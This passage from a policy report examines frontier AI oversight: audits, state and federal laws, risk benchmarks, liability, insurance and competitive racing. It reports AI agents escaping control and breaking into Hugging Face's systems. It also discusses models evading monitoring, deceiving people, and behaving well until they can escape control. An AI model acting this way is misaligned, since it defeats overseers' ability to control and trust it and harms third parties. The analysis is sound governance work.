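METR is funded by donations rather than fees, but it depends on companies for access, and a company that disliked its findings could refuse access next time. The record so far is encouraging, since Anthropic gave METR's staff much deeper access later in 2026 even though METR had criticised its February risk report. But Anthropic also decided which evidence to redact, and no law gave METR a way to contest those decisions.

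Commercial auditors have a conflict of interest, since a client that pays for an audit can hire someone more lenient the following year. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both leave the hiring to the developer, though the bill adds federal licences for the verification organisations and a yearly report to Congress on how independent they are. A regulator could avoid the conflict by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a levy on developers, but it would need enough expertise to choose them well, which few people outside the companies have.

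### How much an audit can assure

How much confidence an audit justifies varies widely with how much work the auditor does. Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, neither of which is a guarantee. For limited assurance, the auditor reads documents, asks questions and reports that nothing suspicious came up. For reasonable assurance, the auditor tests the underlying records and states that the claim is correct in all important respects.

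A developer might claim that its staff review every serious alert about the behaviour of its AI agents. An auditor can confirm that this procedure exists by reading the policy and interviewing the manager, but must trace what happened to a sample of alerts to find out whether staff follow it. If staff had neglected one alert in a hundred, a random sample of 50 would have only a 39% chance of including a neglected one, while a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance.

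Auditors who sample records are likely to catch carelessness but can easily miss concealment. If managers removed embarrassing alerts from the records, or a model kept its actions from triggering alerts, even a very large sample could show no problems. To guard against this, auditors need to collect evidence independently, for example by planting a fake incident and checking whether anyone responds. Yearly visits are also too infrequent for companies whose models improve from month to month. This is an argument for the FRONTIER Act's verification organisations, which could see unredacted records at any time.

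Auditors can also be thorough but check the wrong thing. Illinois requires a compliance audit, which establishes whether a developer did what the law and the developer's own framework demand. A company with a lenient framework can pass with the highest level of assurance. METR's review of Anthropic's August report instead examined whether the company's argument about risk was sound, which matters more for safety. But for the section on misalignment, METR worked from the written report alone and could not check whether the facts in it were true.

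### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a large American developer uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that can do much of the company's research. For a year, thousands of employees use the model, but nobody outside the company does.

California has the most specific rules in force for this case. The developer doesn't have to publish a report on the model until it releases the model. But its framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and it must review its safeguards before using the model extensively. The Office of Emergency Services receives a non-public summary of the risk, normally every three months. New York and Illinois will apply laws based on the same template. From 2028, the auditor in Illinois could check whether the developer kept its promises about internal use.

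Suppose the model breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, and nobody is hurt. California counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The developer would still have to report the break-in if the model had deceived the developer to evade monitoring in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, but the developer could dispute whether that had happened. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would close this gap by listing loss of control as an incident without requiring an injury.

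Whether the EU's AI Act covers an unreleased model depends on what the developer does with it. The Act applies to models on the EU market, and it exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and that nobody's rights are affected. If the model writes most of the code for a chatbot that the developer sells in Europe, a regulator could argue that this work is essential to the chatbot. The developer could reply that it has sold the chatbot and not the model. If the developer plans to release the model later, it must notify the Commission while the model is still in development, so the AI Office would know that the model exists.

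The federal testing programme is voluntary and concerns access before a release, so it would require nothing. China's Interim Measures exempt developers that offer no service to the public, so they would not apply to a comparable model in a Chinese company. The White House Accord does cover training, so a signatory should monitor the model and have an outsider check the controls, but the signatory would face no penalty for doing neither.

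The FRONTIER Act is the only one of these measures that would let an American official suspend the model's internal use. Until Congress passes it or something similar, an official who believed the model was dangerous would have to persuade the company to stop using it, or use a law written for another purpose.

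## What it means to call the risk under-prioritised

A risk is under-prioritised if it gets less effort, money, time or authority than some benchmark requires. If critics don't name the benchmark, a company can defend itself by choosing one that is easy to meet. A risk can be high without being under-prioritised, because a company might already be doing everything useful about it. A company might also under-prioritise a small risk by ignoring it when it could remove it with little effort or money.

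### Four benchmarks

One benchmark is whether the company did what it promised in its own safety framework. Another is practice in other hazardous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. A third is the level of risk the public would accept if asked.

The fourth, which comes from economics, is the level of caution that minimises total expected loss. If precautions cost C per year and leave a yearly chance p of a disaster that does harm H, the total is C + p × H. Society should add precautions as long as another dollar spent on them reduces p × H by more than a dollar. C includes the benefits people lose when a useful model arrives late, and H includes harm to everyone, regardless of who pays for it.

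Suppose a company's framework promises to keep the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster below one in 1,000. With these invented figures, it can choose among three levels of safeguards:

| Yearly cost of safeguards | Yearly chance of disaster | Expected harm per year | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 2,000 | $500 million | $600 million |
| $300 million | 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $400 million |
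| $1.3 billion | 1 in 1 million | $1 million | $1.301 billion |

With the cheapest safeguards, the company keeps its promise, but the total loss is $200 million a year higher than it needs to be. The middle level minimises the total loss, but the risk would still be too high if the public accepted at most one in 100,000, or if the company had to meet another industry's limit of one in a million. The most expensive safeguards meet both limits, but the last $1 billion a year of spending prevents only $99 million in expected harm. A company and its critics could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the risk gets enough priority if they used different standards.

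### Scores against other industries' practice

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has made the most detailed comparison with other industries. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. One criterion is whether a framework states the maximum risk the company will accept in each area. Scores on each criterion range from 0% if the framework never mentions the subject to 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Phrases like "we may consider" earn less than firm commitments.

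Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%.

AI's novelty helps to explain why even this imaginary company falls short of 100%, but it is a weaker excuse for the gap between 18% and 54%, since each missing provision already exists in some competitor's framework. The gap is widest in governance, where the median was 20% and copying the best provisions would have earned 75%. Companies need no scientific advance to appoint auditors and risk officers, yet seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit and most did not mention a dedicated executive risk officer.

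SaferAI calls its criteria aspirational and says low scores may be natural in such a young field. Ziosi and colleagues are more critical. They find that safety practices in frontier AI are often misaligned with established risk management and may undermine it. But older industries developed many of their practices by learning from accidents. AI developers may not be able to learn this way if the first catastrophe is irreversible, so even meeting all of SaferAI's criteria might not be enough.

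For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Besides frameworks, these indicators cover topics such as test results, whistleblower protection, privacy and military work. Each reviewer decided how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, the same grade as in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for "existential safety", which covers plans and research for keeping very capable systems under control, and no company got better than a D+ in that area.

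Five companies appear in both assessments:

| | Framework score, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The institute's reviewers used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade the frameworks, so the two results are not fully independent. Yet SaferAI gave Anthropic 34%, while the institute gave it a B-. Part of the difference may come from revisions, since SaferAI scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025 and the institute collected evidence until June 2026. The rest is presumably due to how strict the scorers were. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing companies than for judging how far the whole industry falls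 short, though the two rankings also differ for Meta and Google DeepMind.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) describes another comparison, which UC Berkeley published in April 2026. It measured Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against high-priority practices for general-purpose AI, probably those that Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, had set out. The four companies followed the practices to varying degrees. The assessment called for better documentation and controls, including in risk assessment and in the management of models after release. eWeek gives no scores, but the criticism points the same way as SaferAI's.

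### From documents to conduct

These assessments rely mostly on what companies publish, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. A company with strong but unpublished procedures would score badly. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that would normally contain them.

SaferAI also checked only whether a framework described a procedure, not whether the procedure was good. A company could score well for having capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model. Even good procedures that staff follow may not reduce the risk much, since Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice.

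The Future of Life Institute surveyed the nine companies to learn more about their conduct, and five completed the survey. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI said it was still implementing its own. OpenAI also disclosed that outside safety tests had finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. The institute could not verify any of these answers.

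Measured against companies' own standards, xAI's failure is the clearest in these studies. But companies can change their standards, and a company that removes a promise from its framework can no longer fail this benchmark by breaking it. Future of Life Institute reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits.

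Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who served on the panel, goes further in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), saying companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Later events only partly fit this claim. OpenAI and Anthropic had both weakened their written pledges, but OpenAI then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic paused in November.

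The scorers have interests of their own. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the institute's reviewers share its concerns. The institute's largest known donation came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Elon Musk donated $10 million in 2015, but the institute still gave his company xAI an F. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, and then ranked it third of twelve. SaferAI disclosed this in the study and published its reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

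A panel that worries about catastrophe may grade every company harshly, but that alone would not explain why Anthropic scored two grade points higher than xAI. Some indicators, however, do favour companies that share the institute's outlook. Companies get credit on one if their leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and on another if they endorse a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence.

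### Staff, money and computing power

Companies publish very little about their spending on safety, which might seem a more objective measure of priority than their documents. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asked how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks.

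The largest sum in the survey is a $25 billion commitment by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It covers curing disease and "AI resilience", and OpenAI did not say in its answer how much would go to each. The foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of it in the twelve months from March 2026. AI resilience includes independent testing and safety research, but also industry standards such as those of a new institute for children's safety. This is charitable spending, so it is not a measure of how much the company itself spends on making its models safe.

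Figures for computing power are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's estimate for its new monitoring system covers only one safeguard. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a research team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, but it dissolved the team the following May. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company added computing power, falling to 2% of the total after a tenfold increase.

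Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions and report its work honestly lowers the risk of losing control of it, and also makes the product easier to sell. Securing the model's weights against theft prevents misuse and also protects a valuable asset. A company that wants to look careful can count all this as safety work, though a critic could exclude it and count only research with no commercial use.

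The share of staff working on safety also depends on the total used. Imagine a company with 4,000 employees, of whom 1,000 are researchers and engineers. Fifty of those 1,000 study how to control future models, and another 150 run dangerous-capability evaluations, build misuse filters or protect the model weights. The company could truthfully say that 20% of its technical staff work on safety, or a critic could count only the first fifty as a share of all employees and correctly report 1.25%. Headcounts will also become less informative as AI systems do more of the research.

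No published figure reliably shows what share of its resources any leading developer spends on managing catastrophic risk. Even a reliable figure would need a benchmark, because 5% could be plenty if the remaining dangers took few resources to fix and far too little if they took many.

Testing time is easier to measure. In the institute's survey, two companies reported that the longest they had given any outside evaluator before a release was between two and three weeks. Testing that is too short to give strong evidence, such as Apollo Research's three days on Astra, is a more direct sign of too little priority than a low percentage of staff working on safety.

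### What the public would accept

Polls show broad support for more caution. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026) found that 86% of American adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed the idea. When pollsters offered four options for the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) found that eight in ten adults want the US government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

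By this benchmark, the federal government falls short because its safety standards for frontier developers are still voluntary. How far the companies fall short is less clear, because respondents did not say how strict the standards should be or how much delay they would tolerate. Respondents were also concerned about more than loss of control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

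*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports on an Australian survey of 933 people. In the survey, 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life.

The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was 16.2%. If the median is roughly right, the risk is five times the level that half of the Australians would refuse. But estimates vary greatly depending on who answers. At the Harvard event that the 2026 paper studied, the typical audience member chose 40–60% before the discussion.

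The headline of Noetel's article comes from another question, in which 94% of respondents wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel, who worked on the survey and favours stronger regulation, compares about 150 deaths a year in air crashes with a risk from AI at least 4,000 times as high. That would be about 600,000 deaths a year, but the figure is an average over a small chance of an enormous disaster, and AI is not killing people at that rate now. Respondents who asked for aviation-level safety may not have been thinking of this calculation. The trade-off questions are better evidence because respondents saw both the risk and what people would give up to avoid it, although they did not have to live with the delay they chose.

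### The argument in five premises

The measurements show companies falling short of practice in other industries, and the US government falling short of what most Americans say they want. Neither result establishes that more caution would reduce total losses, since other industries might be too strict and the public might underestimate what it would give up. The main argument that companies and governments under-prioritise catastrophic risk addresses total expected loss directly. It has five premises:

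1. Developers bear only part of the harm their models could cause.
2. Competition rewards speed over safety.
3. Rivalry between states weakens the governments that could correct this.
4. These pulls change actual decisions.
5. More caution would be worth its cost.

In the example with three levels of safeguards, moving to the middle level costs $200 million a year and prevents $400 million in expected harm. A company that would pay for only 1% of the damage would save just $4 million, so it would lose money by doing what is best for everyone. This could happen even if the company had no competitors. In a race, a company that expected to bear all the damage could also spend too little on safeguards if finishing second would ruin it anyway. The argument therefore holds even if only one of the two incentives is strong.

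Governments could correct either problem, for instance by making companies pay for harm or by setting a limit on speed or risk that binds every competitor. If governments have been slow only because AI is new, the neglect may end as legislators catch up, but it could last much longer if they fear that a rival state would overtake them.

The argument depends on the claim that incentives change decisions. Employees who care about safety, executives who fear a scandal and customers who want reliable products could together be enough to keep a company careful despite commercial pressure. Low framework scores don't prove the claim, because inexperience could produce them as easily as commercial pressure. It is stronger evidence when a company rewrites its pledges to depend on what its competitors do.

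The argument also holds only if more caution would do more good than harm. Delay can hold back medical advances, and a careful developer that slows down may let a careless one take the lead. If those harms outweighed the harm prevented, companies could be giving the risk as much priority as it deserves, even if they were responding to every pressure that critics describe.

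## The premise that companies bear only part of the harm

If the water company's chlorine tank leaks, people in the town breathe the gas, but the company's managers decided how much to spend on the shut-off valve. Economists call harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker an external cost. Courts can shift much of this cost back to the company by making it compensate the residents, but they can't collect more than the company owns.

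### The limit on what a company can lose

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion releases a model that adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe with $50 trillion in damage (five million deaths valued at $10 million each). The expected damage is $500 billion (1% of $50 trillion). The company can lose at most its full $1 trillion value, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion (1% of $1 trillion). Its shareholders would lose their shares but would not have to pay for the remaining damage. The public therefore bears at least 98% of the expected damage.

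A company run purely for profit would pay at most $10 billion for a safeguard that removed this risk, though the public would gain from one that cost up to $500 billion. The company would also have no financial reason to reduce the damage from a catastrophe if the company would still go bankrupt. For example, a safeguard that cut the damage from $50 trillion to $5 trillion would prevent $450 billion in expected harm but save the company nothing.

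Victims might not receive even the $1 trillion. Much of an AI company's value lies in its staff, its algorithms and investors' hopes of future profit, and little of that would be left to sell after a disaster.

Legal scholars call a company "judgment-proof" if it owns too little to compensate its victims in full. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports strong evidence from studies of environmental damage that such companies take less care. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, nevertheless concludes that this is not the main problem in frontier AI. Trout considers whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, many start-ups could not, and OpenAI's position was unclear. Trout also doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act very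 differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

This conclusion holds only for harms of about that size. The catastrophe in the example is 2,500 times larger, and no company could pay for it. But California's Senate Bill 53 counts damage of just over $1 billion as catastrophic, so the richest developers could pay in full for some of the events the law covers. The premise is weak for those events and gets stronger as the damage grows beyond what the developer owns.

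### Why lawsuits return so little of the cost

In the United States, someone harmed by an AI system would usually have to sue for negligence, which means proving that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that reasonable care would have prevented the injury. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that courts judge reasonable care narrowly. After a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Similarly, a developer that ran the standard tests and installed the standard filters would probably escape liability if a criminal got past them, even if its engineers had expected the filters to fail. Courts would probably never consider whether the developer should have built or released the model at all, though that decision may matter most for catastrophic risk.

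Proving what caused the harm can be just as hard. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, give the example of an attacker who uses AI to find a software flaw and write code to exploit it. The victim may never learn that AI played a part, let alone whose model it was. Some contributions to risk are too indirect for any lawsuit. If one developer publishes research that helps others catch up, and a rival then rushes out a dangerous model, the victims can't realistically sue the first developer.

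Nobody can sue over human extinction, and a smaller catastrophe could still leave the legal system unable to function. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. If that is right, ordinary lawsuits would leave most of the expected harm uncompensated, even if they handle smaller accidents well.

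### Strict liability

Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger must pay for the harm this causes, even after taking every reasonable precaution. Weil wants courts to apply this rule, called strict liability, to frontier AI. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, and developers would have a reason to go beyond standard practice when it isn't good enough. But victims would still have to prove that the AI caused the harm, and they couldn't collect more than the company owns.

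Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that the rule could hurt the people it protects. Many victims already have health insurance or similar cover. If developers also insure themselves against the same injuries, customers pay for both policies, the second through higher prices, and the added safety may not be worth the expense. This objection is serious for small, frequent injuries but matters less for catastrophes, because existing policies have low limits and exclude many of the relevant dangers. Trout says this leaves the economy largely uninsured against those dangers.

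Strict liability could also make developers too cautious, since they would pay for all the harm but earn only part of the benefit. Weil answers that customers who value AI would accept higher prices, but this leaves out benefits to people who aren't customers, such as patients helped by a published discovery. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules.

Legislators have mostly moved away from liability. California's governor vetoed a bill that relied on it in 2024 and signed Senate Bill 53, a disclosure law, a year later. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* recounts that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive and the European Parliament let the decision stand. American courts may still have to decide whether AI companies are liable. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety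 risks* (2026) describes a June 2026 suit that includes a strict liability claim over ChatGPT and names Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant. Personal liability gives an executive a reason to be careful that would remain even if the company went bankrupt, but no personal fortune would cover much of a $50 trillion loss.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Because no court could make developers pay after a large enough catastrophe, Weil proposes making them pay earlier. For example, an AI system running a drug trial might deceive people into taking part when it can't find enough volunteers honestly. If some suffered side effects and sued, ordinary damages would cover only their injuries. Weil would add punitive damages for the risk that training or using such a system would cause a much larger catastrophe.

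Whether this works depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. If there were 1,000, courts could make developers pay for the $50 trillion catastrophe in advance by charging $50 billion for each near miss. With only ten, each payment would have to be $5 trillion, five times what the company in the example is worth. Weil accepts that the method fails if near misses are rare. Near misses could be rarest for the most dangerous systems, because a model that understood its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control.

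Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that such damages might violate the constitutional right to due process, and that courts' estimates of the larger risk would vary wildly. Developers might then find it safer to spend money on lawyers than on safeguards. They could also try to prevent the near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. One reply to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes this problem and suggests giving heavy weight to how closely the smaller harm is tied to the larger risk. That would help, but courts would have to judge a connection that AI researchers dispute.

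### Compulsory insurance

Insurance turns a possible future loss into a premium that a company pays every year. In the example, the expected payout on a $20 billion policy is 1% of that, or $200 million. For a start-up with $1 billion in assets, that is 20 times the $10 million it could expect to lose without insurance. For the trillion-dollar company, $200 million is small compared with the $10 billion it already stands to lose, and tiny compared with the public's $500 billion. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out that insurance also depends on liability, since a company that doesn't have to pay for harm has little to insure.

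For the largest developers, the main benefit of insurance would be an outside inspector with money at stake. Trout proposes that the few frontier companies carry at least about $2 billion in cover for named catastrophic risks, and not buy it from their own subsidiaries. Ideally, they would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. American nuclear operators did this after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and their mutual insures only companies that belong to the industry's inspection body.

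Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI safer, because insurers largely failed to improve cybersecurity. Cyber insurers had little data on past attacks and assessed customers' security by questionnaire. They mostly based premiums on revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. After an unexpected wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, they doubled or tripled many premiums. AI insurers would have even less data, and nobody agrees on which safeguards work best.

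Trout replies that insurers can refuse to cover companies that lack certain safeguards, and that even a crude premium discourages risky activity if it rises with the scale of a company's operations. Evidence from the nuclear industry supports both sides. The industry's liability insurer employs engineers who inspect plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find, but Three Mile Island had liability insurance when its reactor partly melted down.

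For risks too large for any insurer, Trout's 2024 paper proposes a mandatory government fee on every large training run. Officials would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers, with payments designed to reward honest answers. Of all these proposals, this one deals most directly with the possibility that a catastrophe leaves the company bankrupt or no courts to sue in, because the company pays before anything goes wrong. But the size of the fee depends heavily on the experts' estimate. In the example, the fee would be $500 billion, effectively a ban, if they put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and $5 billion if they put it at 0.01%.

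### California's suit against OpenAI

California is testing how the law treats a lesser incident. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He also accuses OpenAI of missing or ignoring signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27.

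The state does not have to show that Hugging Face suffered a large loss, because its case relies on a law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. This matters because the damage was limited. The agents reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models or datasets. The nuisance claim, like Weil's near-miss damages, is meant to address the danger as well as the harm. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) makes the external-cost argument directly, objecting that the public would "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments.

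California wants court orders that change how OpenAI works, the return of improperly obtained money, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. The penalties would total $400,000 if a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, or $5 billion if the judge counted a million misled users separately. The court orders could matter more than either sum, because they could restrict the tests.

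OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also discussed the safeguards and reports that followed the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In a newsletter on 22 November, Bonta accused OpenAI of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, 2026, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*). There was no public sign of a hearing or ruling by early December.

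Conditions in this suit unusually favour California, because OpenAI acknowledges that its models carried out the attack and still has assets, and the courts are working. A victory would show that the law can punish a developer for a near miss, but not that it could do much about a catastrophe.

### Other reasons for companies to be careful

Careless developers risk losing customers as well as being sued. Customers avoid unreliable products, so a developer that stopped its models from inventing facts would gain an advantage over its rivals. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this argument. But customers can't easily see that a product carries a small chance of catastrophe, and most of the victims would be people who aren't customers. Trout cites a survey in which about 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to get more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the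 examples of such research included everyday problems like biased decisions, which is modest evidence that researchers consider rare disasters more neglected than everyday problems.

A scandal can also ruin a company's reputation. After the Three Mile Island accident, the backlash damaged the whole American nuclear industry, and its members began to inspect one another. Because such damage is shared, companies have a reason to watch their rivals, but a careless company bears only part of the harm from a scandal it causes.

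The prospect of losing customers and their reputation makes companies more careful about accidents they would survive. It adds no incentive to prevent accidents that would bankrupt them anyway, so it doesn't narrow the gap in the trillion-dollar example, where the company's $10 billion expected loss already assumes that it loses everything.

Regulators' penalties stop there too, but an official who can block a release can do so whether the possible damage is $1 billion or $50 trillion. The Hugging Face incident shows that officials and companies can react quickly to a warning. Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, 15 states had demanded answers, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that by late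 August OpenAI had said it would slow development and Alabama had opened an investigation. But this reaction followed a visible failure, and American officials still have few powers to act before one.

Even allowing for bankruptcy, the strongest objection to this premise is that founders and staff would be victims too. Models of AI races include this as a harm that all competitors share. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, a 1% chance of it is a 1% chance of death for the chief executive, and bankruptcy can't reduce that risk. This fear grows with the share of humanity at risk. But it extends only to the executive's own life and perhaps the lives of family and friends, and some people would accept a 1% risk of death for enough wealth or a place in history.

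Concern for strangers can extend to harm that companies don't bear, and many people at these companies say they feel it. But it may not prevent that harm if people misjudge the risk. Trout describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which the chance of a disastrous mistake rises with the number of people who can act alone, even if all of them mean well. If five well-meaning developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would release it.

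## The premise that competition rewards speed over safety

A company whose founders and staff fear a catastrophe may still hurry if it expects a rival to hurry. When finishing first brings a large prize, a company that slows down alone gives up much of its chance of winning and removes only part of the danger.

### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies are developing the same powerful system, and each decides once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to work carefully or fast. In this invented example, the winner earns 100. If there is a disaster, neither company gets the prize and each loses 200, whichever caused it. Each has a 50% chance of winning if they work at the same pace, but if only one goes fast, it has an 80% chance. The risk of disaster is 2% if both are careful, 6% if one is fast and 10% if both are.

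If both are careful, each company has a 98% chance of avoiding disaster and then wins 100 half the time, which is worth 49. The 2% chance of losing 200 takes off 4, leaving 45. The same calculation gives the company's other payoffs:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 45 | 6.8 |
| Company is fast | 63.2 | 25 |

Each company earns more by going fast, whatever its rival does, so both go fast and get 25 each. If both had been careful, they would have got 45 each and the risk of disaster would have been a fifth as high. This happens even though neither company has misjudged the risk or ignored its own losses. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

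A company would go slow if it stood to lose enough in a disaster. Whatever its rival does, going fast raises its expected winnings by 26.2 and the risk of disaster by four percentage points. Going fast is therefore the better choice for the company unless a disaster would make it lose more than 655, since 4% of 655 is 26.2. That is more than six times the prize, and a company can't lose more than it owns, so it may never face a loss that large. Any further harm falls on others, which makes the race harder to stop. An executive who expects to die in the disaster might put the loss much higher.

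Both companies would gain from a rule that binds every competitor. If it made them both careful, each would earn 20 more than in the race. But each could then earn another 18.2 by secretly going fast, so the rule needs enforcement.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to treating AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race too. The two-company game leaves this out, since each company chooses only once. Suppose they chose every month, with the same payoffs each time, and could see each other's choices. A company that sped up would gain 18.2 in the first month, but after its rival sped up too, it would earn 20 less in every later month than if both had stayed careful. Companies that give enough weight to later earnings could therefore stay careful without any rule. This is less likely to work if a company can hide its pace for a year,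 or if the first to arrive wins so much that later months no longer matter.

### More competitors, and a prize not worth having

In an early formal model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman let any number of competitors choose how much speed to give up for safety. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises the model, each competitor has a capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. A competitor's score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins, but a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

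Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.7 and its only rival has 0.5 and takes no precautions. The leader stays ahead only if its safety level is below 0.2, the size of its lead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding competitors can increase the danger. They also found that letting competitors know more about one another's capabilities can increase it, because a company that knows it is slightly behind can see that cutting safety could put it ahead.

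In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry spends more on speed and disaster becomes more likely. If the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

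The two-company game can show how a chief executive could sincerely believe that the race is bad even for the company and still stay in it. If a disaster costs each company 500 instead of 200, two fast companies expect to lose 5 each. A company that switched to careful work while its rival stayed fast would expect to lose 11.2. One that left the race would lose 10 even if its rival then became careful, because it would still suffer from a disaster and could no longer win the prize. Racing is therefore the least bad choice for each company. Dziuda says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

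The model also implies that restricting computing power to slow the race could make a concentrated industry less safe. In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They also lower the risk when there are few companies, because each can put more into safety as well as speed, but they raise it when there are many.

### When companies can watch each other

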